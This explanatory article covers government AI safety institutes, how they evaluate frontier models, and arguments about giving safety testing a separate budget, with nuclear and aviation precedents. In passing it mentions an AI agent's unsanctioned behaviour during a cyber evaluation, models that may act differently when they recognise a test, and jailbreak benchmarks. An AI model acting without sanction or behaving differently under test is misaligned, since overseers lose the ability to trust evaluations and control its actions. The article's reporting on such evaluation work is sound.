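# Government AI safety institutes and whether safety work should have its own budget

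## What the institutes do and what separate funding means

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. A dangerous capability might be skill at breaking into computer networks, or the knowledge to help someone make a biological weapon. A safeguard is anything the developer builds in to keep users from such abilities, such as training a chatbot to refuse certain requests. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Around ten governments have set up such a body since 2023, though not all of them put the word "safety" in its name. Most of the institutes began inside a ministry that was also responsible for promoting the development, sale and use of AI. This raises the question of whether the testing should have its own budget and organisation or share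 them with that other work.

Britain acted first, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. This became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November, the month of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States also announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has since been renamed again; its official page at its host, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Nearly everything written about the centre between the two renamings calls it CAISI. Japan founded an institute in February 2024, and by the end of May the European Union had its AI Office and Singapore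 had given the role to an existing research centre. Canada and South Korea followed in November 2024, France and India in January 2025, and Australia announced an institute in November 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link these bodies in an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

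### What the first institutes had in common

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) looked at seven of these institutes and identified the British, American and Japanese ones as a "first wave" with a common design. All three were technical government bodies with researchers and engineers at their core, and none was a regulator. Their mandates covered the safety of advanced AI and left the rest of AI policy to others. The institutes were at most eleven months old at the time, so the paper describes their designs and early habits more than their results. Only the British institute had published significant work on actual tests, and the Japanese one had announced that it would do no research and development itself.

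Without regulatory power, an institute cannot make a developer hand over a model or delay a release. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper, said the institute would not declare any system "safe" and would take no responsibility for release decisions. It relied on a pledge by leading companies to give priority access to their systems. The American centre also works through voluntary agreements, and the framework the White House settled in August 2026 for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary too, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Voluntary cooperation can fall short. Araujo and colleagues cite press reports from April 2024 that companies had not given AISI the access it wanted, which AISI denied. They also think an institute's place in government gives it some leverage, since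 a company that refuses may bring on stricter rules. The European Union's AI Office is the exception because it can enforce a law.

The same study describes evaluations as the institutes' main work and groups their other activities into research, standards and cooperation. Much of the research is about how to test. AISI, for example, has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Some of the research is about how to make systems safer or how to argue that they are safe. AISI has explored "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in one particular setting. The UK government said at the outset that this wider research was needed because evaluations may fail to find the limits of what a model can do, so other approaches to safety were also needed.

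Standards work means writing down how to do a test so that results from different teams are comparable. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces a draft of this kind, on which the American centre asked for public comments in November 2026. "SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI, and "uplift" is the extra help a person gets from a model when attempting something harmful. Such documents are not binding on their own, though a regulator or standards body may later adopt them.

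The institutes cooperate through bilateral agreements and the international network. At the San Francisco meeting, NIST announced findings from the members' first joint test. The network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises that guidance.

### One evaluation, from access to report

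An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The main example here is AISI's testing of the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with details from other institutes where they show a step more clearly.

An institute first needs access to the models it tests. Anyone can try a released model as a customer, but testing before release needs the developer's consent and often a different version of the product. In May 2026 the American centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators test models before and after release. Developers frequently supply models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). When a model refuses to write attack code, testers learn about its refusals but very little about its skill. The agreements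 also allow testing in classified settings, with experts from several agencies. Testing after release is also useful because some evidence, such as evidence about harms to society, may only appear in usage data and incident reports.

The team then has to decide what it wants to know. France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators who are short of time, computing, access or expertise, as most are, to ask which decision the result will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. It also advises them to run light tests before heavy ones.

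AISI tests models' hacking ability with a set of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks include reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), cryptography, and finding and exploiting software flaws. A common format for such tests is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak program to retrieve hidden text. A model could do well on these tasks and still be unable to combine the steps into a full attack, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many moves in sequence. Writing these tests takes specialists who know how real attacks work, and specialists in other fields are even scarcer. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run national security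 evaluations, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge.

Running the tests takes computing. Evaluators rarely get a model's best performance on the first attempt, so they adjust the instructions, the software tools and the amount of text the model may produce, and try again. A team that does too little of this work, called "elicitation", will underestimate the model. One of AISI's measures of hacking skill assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A higher limit might let a model get further, but it would cost more. UK AISI has released a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough, which leaves more computing for tests whose results are still uncertain. The institute also has to pay for containment.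 It has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) during a routine cyber evaluation, and in October 2026 it described changes to the security of its tests.

Somebody must then go through the records. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that when an agent books a flight, the final booking may look correct, and only the full list of steps shows that the agent made a serious mistake on the way (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

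An evaluation produces a set of measurements. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, against 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The gap between the top two may well be noise, but their lead over the others is harder to attribute to chance. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had already described that model as a step up over earlier ones, so GPT-5.5's result suggested that the jump was not limited to one company. An institute also has to decide how much to publish. Canada's institute favours being open about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold details that could help an attacker or leak into the training of future models.

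AISI's researchers have said that the latest models are beginning to exceed the limits of their cyber tests, so the institute has to keep building harder ones. Staff, specialists and computing are therefore ongoing costs, and institutes differ widely in what they can afford. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues counted dozens of researchers in the British institute and around a dozen staff in the American one. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the American centre was allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

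### Growth programmes and four degrees of separation

Growth programmes are the other kind of spending. They use public money to increase AI investment, capability or use, and may pay for computing capacity, start-up funds, or schemes to get businesses and public services to adopt AI. Britain's AI Research Resource, for example, provides specialised computing to AI researchers. It includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at Bristol University that the government announced in 2023 as one of the most powerful in Europe for AI.

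Safety work and growth work can be hard to separate in the accounts. The UK government promised AISI priority access to the AI Research Resource, so a growth programme was to supply some of the institute's computing. AISI's predecessor, the taskforce, combined safety research with finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British AI capabilities. In November 2023 the safety research moved to the new institute, while the other tasks stayed with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the institute also belonged to. Safety work was then separate in one sense but not in another, so it helps to name four different senses of "separate".

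An institute has its own **budget line** when the government's published spending plans give an amount for it by name. The budget line may come with a ring-fence, a rule against moving money from one purpose to another. Without a ring-fence, a budget line makes a cut easier to notice but does not prevent one.

An institute can be a separate organisation, with its own head who chooses the staff and is responsible for the reports, rather than a team in a larger directorate. This separation can be partial. The American centre has had its own directors, but it is part of NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce.

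**A parent department without a growth mission.** A public body's parent department is the ministry that houses it, sets its budget and answers for it. Separation in this sense means that the ministry has no duty to increase AI investment or use. This would rule out a ministry of industry but might allow an interior ministry.

A **statutory mandate** lists the institute's tasks in law, so changing them takes another law. AISI began with something weaker, a policy paper from the science minister. In it, the minister promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

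A hypothetical country shows how a unit can have one of these without the others. Its parliament votes 30 million a year for a Model Testing Unit, on a separate, ring-fenced budget line. The unit is not independent in any other way. Its staff work in the AI directorate of the economy ministry, under an official whose main task is to attract data centres, and the minister can quickly rewrite the letter that contains their instructions. Some years later, the government turns the unit into an agency with its own director and moves it to the interior ministry, which has no growth mission. The treasury also folds the 30 million into that ministry's general security budget, so the director has to compete with the border police for money. Parliament then passes a law that requires the agency to test every frontier model but doesn't provide any funding, and by the following spring the agency can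 afford to test only two.

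## The arguments for and against separate safety budgets

Supporters of separation expect safety testing to lose out when the same ministry is responsible for AI growth, because the results of testing are harder to count and the minister mainly wants growth. Opponents expect a small, separate safety body to have less money and be easier to ignore. Some arguments for separation justify only a named budget line, while others would require a separate organisation or a different parent department.

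### Staff drift and the multitask model

A ministry can measure adoption fairly easily by counting the firms that joined a scheme or the investment a new data centre brought. Safety work is harder to measure, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives a reason. Most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, so one good demonstration may be enough. Safety research has to show that a system will not do something even when a determined person tries to make it, and passing many tests does not prove that. Officials who spend a year testing models and find nothing alarming have little to show for it, since the models may have been safe or the tests may have been weak. If promotions and next year's budget depend on visible results, staff have a reason to move to adoption work.

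The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. An employer (the "principal") wants a worker (the "agent") to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores will probably spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity or clear writing, which the test misses. For a safety institute, the principal is the government, the agent is the ministry's AI staff, and the two tasks are adoption and safety. Civil servants rarely earn commission, so "pay" here means any reward that depends on measured results, including promotion and praise.

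Suppose the government can measure only adoption, and measures it with some random error. It offers a fixed salary plus a reward of α₁ for each unit of measured adoption. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, if the agent does some of both tasks, the best reward is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The symbols have these meanings:

- B₁ is the value to the government of one more unit of effort on adoption, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of effort on safety.
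- C is the agent's personal cost of effort. C₁₁ is the rate at which extra adoption work becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of it, and C₂₂ is the same rate for safety work.
- C₁₂ is the amount by which more work on one task makes extra work on the other more burdensome. It is positive when the tasks compete for the same hours and negative when they help each other.
- r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the error in measuring adoption. When either is large, a reward tied to the measurement exposes the agent to a lot of unwelcome luck, and the government has to compensate for that.

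The agent gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units of safety effort for each extra unit of adoption effort, so the numerator of the formula is the value of the adoption gained minus the value of the safety lost.

Suppose C₁₁, C₂₂, r·σ² and B₁ all equal 1, and C₁₂ equals 0.5. Each extra unit of adoption effort then reduces safety effort by half a unit. If safety is worth as much as adoption (B₂ = 1), the top of the formula is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the bottom is 1 + (1 − 0.25) = 1.75, so the best reward for adoption is 0.5/1.75, or about 0.29. If safety is worth twice as much (B₂ = 2), the half unit of safety lost is worth the same as the unit of adoption gained, and the best reward is zero. The government should then pay a flat salary and set no adoption targets, even though it values adoption and can measure it.

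Suppose the government gives the two tasks to separate bodies, so that work on one no longer adds to the burden of the other. C₁₂ becomes zero, and the formula simplifies to B₁/(1 + r·σ²·C₁₁) = 0.5. The adoption body can use this reward however much safety is worth, because its staff have no safety work to neglect. In this example, separation helps both growth and safety, since a joint ministry would have to limit its adoption targets to protect the testing.

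Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar result elsewhere in the paper, where a principal divides many small tasks between two identical agents. They find that the principal should make one agent responsible for each task, and should give the hardest tasks to measure to one agent and the easiest to the other. They assume that the tasks do not complement one another, but in AI they might, because evaluators may do better work when they sit near the engineers and computers that a growth programme pays for. In the formula this would make C₁₂ negative. With C₁₂ at −0.5 and B₂ at 1, the best reward for adoption in a joint ministry is 1.5/1.75, or 0.86, which is higher than the 0.5 under separation. The case for splitting the tasks therefore depends on whether they mostly compete or mostly help each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss evidence from sales forces and fast-food franchises, which is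 of little use for judging AI ministries.

The model also leaves open what would motivate staff at a separate safety institute. Nobody can measure their output, so they would earn no reward for results there either. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without incentive pay because they enjoy it up to a point. A separate institute would likewise have to recruit people who care about the work and about their standing among other researchers. It might also acquire targets of its own, such as the number of models tested each year. These could recreate the original problem within the institute by drawing staff towards quick tests and away from slow research into whether the tests are any good.

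The formula also assumes that the government cares about safety and sets targets accordingly. A minister who placed no value on safety (B₂ = 0) would set the reward for adoption at 0.57, about twice the 0.29 that suits a government that values the two tasks equally. Staff would then drift towards adoption work because the minister had directed them to. Such a minister would also have little reason to fund a separate safety body properly, so a legal mandate or a different parent department might help more than creating one.

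A government that accepts the whole argument can still choose a less drastic remedy than a split. It can set weak adoption targets for the joint staff or forbid managers to reassign evaluators to other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat such restrictions as a substitute for performance pay, and they think bureaucracies have so many rules partly because their output is hard to measure.

### Markets, credibility and influence

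Another argument is that companies tend to spend less on safety work than it is worth to society. A developer that designs a better test for biological-weapons knowledge pays the whole cost, but the benefit goes to everyone an attack might have harmed, and competitors can copy the test once it is public. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that competition makes the shortfall worse, because companies and countries in a race have an incentive to put their people and AI systems to work on capabilities. It adds that fast progress leaves less time to use each generation of models for safety research before the next one replaces it.

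The benefits of safety work are not always easy to share, though. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, where even rivals could gain from working together. It also warns that methods for drawing more dangerous behaviour out of a model could be too sensitive to share. Companies are unlikely to fund enough of the research that can be shared, and they may be unable to do the secret research without government help, so public money has a role in both.

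The market-failure argument justifies public spending on safety, but not a particular choice of ministry to control it. A growth ministry could pay for safety research through grants, as some innovation agencies do. The argument supports a separate budget only if a growth ministry would neglect safety for the same reason companies do. That is plausible if the ministry's staff choose projects by expected commercial return, but less plausible if a separate panel awards safety grants from a fixed sum, using its own criteria.

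Credibility is a stronger reason for a separate organisation. Suppose an institute reports that a model has good safeguards while its parent ministry is trying to persuade the model's developer to build an office in the country. Outsiders have reason to be suspicious, because the ministry gains from good news. The same report would be more convincing from a body with no stake in the investment. Governments have used similar reasoning when they split promotion from oversight in nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling. Separation does less for the credibility of warnings. If an institute inside a growth ministry says that a model is dangerous, it is speaking against the ministry's interest, and people may believe it more readily for that reason.

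An independent body can be biased too. Its budget may grow when models look dangerous, which gives it a reason to stress bad news. If companies provide access voluntarily, it also has a reason to avoid offending them, whichever minister it answers to. Publishing its methods and letting other teams repeat the tests would help reduce both biases. An institute can do this whether or not it is independent, except where the details would help an attacker.

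Critics of the credibility argument usually reply that independence reduces an institute's influence. Evaluators who work beside the officials negotiating with a developer can raise a problem before the minister signs an agreement. An isolated institute may publish an accurate warning that nobody in the growth ministry reads until the agreement is final. It might also struggle to get staff and computers. Good evaluators can earn far more at the companies whose models they test, and growth programmes already pay for skilled staff and for computers like those promised to the British institute.

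These objections are serious for an institute under a distant ministry with no claim on the shared computers, but weak against a named budget line for a team that stays where it is. Separate organisations can also share a supercomputer, provided their agreement states who has priority when it is full. Otherwise, the safety body would depend on the goodwill of the people running a growth programme with its own customers.

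### When a ring-fence adds money

Supporters of a named budget line also want to stop ministries from diverting safety money unnoticed. If the money sits inside a large AI programme, officials can spend some of it on a delayed data centre without changing the programme's published total.

A separate budget line is also easier to cut because it is more visible. A treasury official looking for savings can quickly find a small line labelled "AI safety", and few businesses will complain when it is cut. The same work inside a popular computing programme might survive because nobody looked at it closely. A separate line therefore protects safety work well from officials inside the ministry, but poorly from a hostile treasury or a new government.

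Even a ring-fence may add nothing to safety spending, because a department can comply with it and then cut the safety spending it already funds itself. Suppose a hypothetical department has 100 million a year of its own. Its ministers want to spend 20 million on safety and 80 million on growth, and would still want to spend 20 million on safety if the department had more money. The treasury then offers an additional grant ring-fenced for safety.

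| Arrangement | Department's own money for safety | Ring-fenced grant | Total for safety | Total for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 20 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Grant of 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| Grant of 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Grant of 10, department must keep spending its own 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 80 |

The department spends all of a 10 million grant on safety, as the rule requires, but cuts its own contribution from 20 million to 10 million and gives the difference to growth. An auditor who checked only the grant would find nothing wrong, yet the safety team is no better off. A grant of 30 million adds only 10 million to safety spending, because the department can still withdraw the 20 million it was already contributing. In the last row, a much smaller grant adds the same amount because the department's own spending is also protected.

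Ring-fences may matter more in years when budgets are cut. Suppose the treasury offers no grant and cuts the department's budget from 100 million to 85 million, and ministers want to take 12 million of that cut from the safety team's 20 million, leaving it with 8 million. Ring-fencing the 20 million would prevent this, so the ring-fence would be worth 12 million to the team that year, even though it made no difference the year before.

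A department can also recover money without cutting the grant, for example by charging the institute for office space or computing that used to be free. To find out whether a ring-fence has worked, an evaluator has to compare everything the safety team received before and after, including free services, with what the department would otherwise have given it. That last amount is always a guess, because nobody can observe the budget ministers would have chosen without the rule.

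### Whether safety increases trust and use

Some supporters of safety spending say that it need not compete with growth, because safety work makes people trust AI and people who trust AI use more of it. If so, a growth ministry would have its own reason to pay for testing. In one version of this argument, from an article published by Global Government Forum, independent oversight is essential for adoption to succeed because trust in government and companies is low in Britain.

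The largest recent survey gives this only limited support. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, questioned over 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 66% said they intentionally used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, according to The New Times. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore use AI regularly without being willing to trust it. KPMG helped to fund the work, although *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) states that the university team conducted it independently.

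American polling shows a similar gap. A Quinnipiac University poll from spring 2026 found that 76% of Americans trusted AI rarely or only sometimes. HumanXAI's *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports that the share who never used AI tools had fallen to 27%, from 33% in an earlier poll. Use can evidently grow while most people remain wary. Trust could still have an effect, since people might use AI even more if they trusted it. They might also ask a chatbot for a recipe but not let one handle their tax return, a difference that a single question about "use" would miss.

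Direct survey evidence is more encouraging. *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the Tech Policy Design Institute surveyed more than 2,300 Australians, and 70% said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place. But people don't always do what they say they would. The question was also about rules, which most safety institutes have no power to make.

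The effect of government testing presumably depends on whether people trust the government doing it. Across 25 countries, a median of 55% of adults had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI, and 32% did not, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025). In India, 89% had at least some trust. An official announcement that a model has passed its tests might reassure many people there but far fewer in a country where the public distrusts the government on AI.

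Only an experiment could separate cause from coincidence. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, an entry in a register of social science trials, describes one that comes fairly close. The researchers randomly give people one of six kinds of information, including warnings about biased algorithms and about privacy, and then ask how willing they are to use AI. But nobody is told that a public body has tested a model. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents instead choose between pairs of imaginary regulations, which vary in their purpose (protecting people or promoting innovation), in who writes them (governments or technology firms) and in whether they are national or international. That can show which rules people prefer, but not whether the rules would change how much AI they use.

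To test this directly, researchers could tell a random half of a group that a government institute had examined a model, then record everyone's use of it over several months. To learn whether separation matters, they could also vary which ministry they say the institute belongs to. None of the studies above does either, so the claim that safety testing increases trust, and that trust increases adoption, remains a hypothesis that some survey answers support. It is also a risky justification for a budget, because a ministry that pays for testing only to increase adoption has a good reason to stop if adoption rises anyway, as it has been.

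### The one-third proposal

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known proposal for a minimum share of spending on safety. It calls on major technology companies and public funders to give at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton helped develop the methods behind current AI, and the University of Oxford (2024) described the paper's backers as twenty-five of the world's leading AI scientists.

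Their main reason was the imbalance between safety and capabilities research. They cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, while companies were tripling their investment in training the most advanced models each year. They also argued that open safety problems are unlikely to disappear as models get better. Developers can often make models more capable by training bigger ones with more computing power, but they can't count on this to reveal why a model behaves as it does, or whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Without progress on such problems, developers have to choose between releasing unsafe systems and falling behind less careful competitors.

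The same paper recommended far more money and talent for the government bodies that oversee AI. It did not ask for a separate ministry or organisation, and a department could meet the one-third target inside a growth programme. The paper gave no calculation for choosing a third instead of a fifth or a half, but presented the share as comparable to spending on capabilities and proportionate to the stakes. The Logic noted that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a higher ratio, as high as one to one.

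A safety budget set as a fixed share of government AI spending rises automatically when that spending does, and outsiders can check it with one division. But a fixed share may suit a safety institute badly, because testing a frontier model costs roughly the same whether a country's research budget is small or large. A third of a small budget might not pay for a single good team. If the budget rose suddenly, there could also be too few competent people available to spend it.

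Three years later, the economist Li Gan took up the idea of a fixed share in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The paper models an AI company that initially gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to paying customers. A regulator that wants more safety research must take computing power from either capability research or customers. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. It also delays the point at which the computing power used for capability research can go to customers instead. Which source is better depends largely on how much customers would gain from that additional computing power.

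Gan's most relevant finding for the one-third proposal is that a regulator who fixes a constant share for safety, before knowing how productive safety research will be, loses little compared with one who knows in advance. An important exception is when the safety work also advances capabilities. In the main scenario, where the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, extra safety research paid for by customers and concentrated early in the period reduces it to 51%. Gan presents such figures as consequences of the scenario's assumptions, not estimates of the real risk. The model is also about a company's computers, so it gives a government some reason to think fixed shares are workable but no support for a third in particular.

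Setting the safety budget as a share of research spending also gives a funder a reason to relabel its projects. If a funder spends 300 million a year on AI research and 15 million of that goes to safety, it needs another 85 million to reach a third. It could move that money into new safety projects, or it could reclassify 85 million of existing grants for reliability and fairness as "safety and ethical use".

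### Whether a "safety" line can be defined

Preventing such relabelling requires a definition of safety research. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers a simple one, under which research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. It finds that researchers and institutions do not follow this definition in practice, since they often treat work on some kinds of harm as marginal or outside the field. The definition would also be hard to apply in a budget, because a grant applicant can describe almost any improvement to a model as harm reduction.

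Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to replace stated aims with measurement. They collected the results of dozens of language models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. From these they calculated a single capability score for each model. Then they checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on well-known safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), scoring each benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. A correlation near 100% means that the benchmark ranks models almost exactly as a general ability test would, and one near zero means that the two rankings are unrelated. Some of their results for chat models were:

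| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not flattering or simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
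| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked general capability closely. A company could improve its scores on these just by training a bigger model and then describe the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They suggest that grants also encourage this, because researchers who want safety money have a reason to present capability work as safety work. They did not measure how often this happens. They advise concentrating on problems that will not go away as models improve, and reporting each new benchmark's correlation with capability.

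That advice is useful for a research funder, but the correlation alone cannot define safety work. A property can be good for safety and also improve with general ability, in which case it may need less public money. The weapons benchmark in the last row of the table is a bigger problem for safety institutes. It is a knowledge test with inverted scores, and more capable models know more biology, so its correlation with general ability is strongly negative. The benchmark measures a capability, as do most of the hacking tests that the British institute runs. Such tests count as safety work because someone uses the results to prevent harm, which cannot be determined from the scores.

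Newer studies have made the measurement look less stable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, re-ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe or unsafe. Its correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 when the researchers averaged accuracy on the safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only how often a model correctly recognised safe records. The benchmark could therefore pass or fail a capability check depending on the scoring method. Under its official scoring rule, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell the two kinds of record apart to some degree.

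With only seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and a benchmark of harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Each model was tested only once on each benchmark, and even 18 models is a small sample, so the later figures may shift too. The 18 models ranked in different orders on three of the benchmarks, so a funder that paid for improvement on one of them might get no improvement on the others.

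Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for a common "safety" quality in a much larger set of 192 models and eight benchmarks. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute. A single underlying quality explained 47% of the differences between models, and the fit was poor. Three qualities explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness on its own is a doubtful goal, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. General capability looks much more like a single quality. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), one factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' scores on capability benchmarks, although the two studies used somewhat different methods. A government can therefore treat capability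 as roughly one thing, but it has to specify which kind of safety it wants to fund.

Some safety research may increase other risks. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling a model's behaviour in fine detail could help prevent the model from acting against its developers, but could also make it more obedient to malicious users. The paper recommends that technical work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) include a short assessment of such dual uses. A funder could ask for the same assessment in every grant application, and could also ask whether the project would make models more capable, since that is when Gan's fixed share becomes a disadvantage.

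These difficulties affect a safety institute's budget much less than they affect a share of all AI research. A finance ministry can define the institute's budget line by listing the tasks, such as testing new models for hacking ability and checking their safeguards, and naming the body that performs them. An auditor can then compare the list with the payroll and computing bills. A one-third rule requires somebody to judge thousands of separate grants, many of which will improve both a model's safety and its usefulness.

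## Nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling: splitting promotion from oversight

Governments separated promotion from oversight long before AI safety institutes existed, and the best-known precedents are American. Congress replaced the Atomic Energy Commission with two agencies in 1974. It narrowed the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote aviation in 1996, after an airliner crash. The Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, then recombined most of its parts in July 2026.

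### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and made commercial nuclear power possible with a 1954 law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, explains in its *History* that this law made the AEC responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The AEC also continued to make nuclear weapons. It wanted safety rules that would protect the public without holding back a young industry, which the NRC describes as a difficult goal.

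The two tasks came into conflict in 1956 over Fermi 1, a reactor planned for Michigan. The AEC's expert safety committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), reported concerns about the project. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recounts that the AEC withheld this report from the governor of Michigan and from the congressional committee on atomic energy. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking while the licence application was still under review, and the AEC then issued a "conditional" construction permit.

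The dual mandate explains this case convincingly, because the AEC hid a safety finding that stood in the way of a project it wanted built. It is harder to show that anyone was hurt as a result. Fermi 1 partially melted down in 1966, but no one was injured. The lasting damage was to trust in the AEC, which the NRC writes put its military and promotional duties first and so gradually lost credibility as a regulator. The NRC is hardly a neutral source, since it was created because of that diagnosis, but the Fermi 1 case supports its account.

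The Energy Reorganization Act, which President Gerald Ford signed in October 1974, gave civilian nuclear regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Weapons, the promotion of nuclear power and other energy work went to what is now the Department of Energy, according to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*. Safety was one motive, but Congress also wanted to gather the government's scattered energy research into one agency. The split was still the most complete of the American ones. The NRC has its own commissioners, budget and legal mandate, and it answers to no department that promotes nuclear power.

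Two months after the NRC opened, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant used a lit candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that burned for more than seven hours. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, in the most serious accident in American commercial nuclear power. The NRC's handling of that crisis led to a major review of its practices. The AEC had approved the construction of both plants, so the accidents are weak evidence against the split. But they show that a regulator with no promotional duty can still miss serious problems. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) covers both successor agencies into the early 1980s, when they survived efforts to dismantle them.

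### The Federal Aviation Administration and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 made the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responsible for both developing civil aviation and regulating its safety. In May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* describes the subsequent criticism of the agency's double role.

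A fire in the cargo hold brought down the plane. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, faulted the airline, the contractor that had packed oxygen generators unsafely, and the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors or fire suppression in that type of hold. The board had recommended such equipment years earlier, but the FAA had decided that the benefit did not justify the cost. An opponent of dual mandates could attribute that decision to the FAA's duty to promote aviation, but safety regulators without such a duty also weigh costs, so the crash alone can't establish whether the mandate was to blame.

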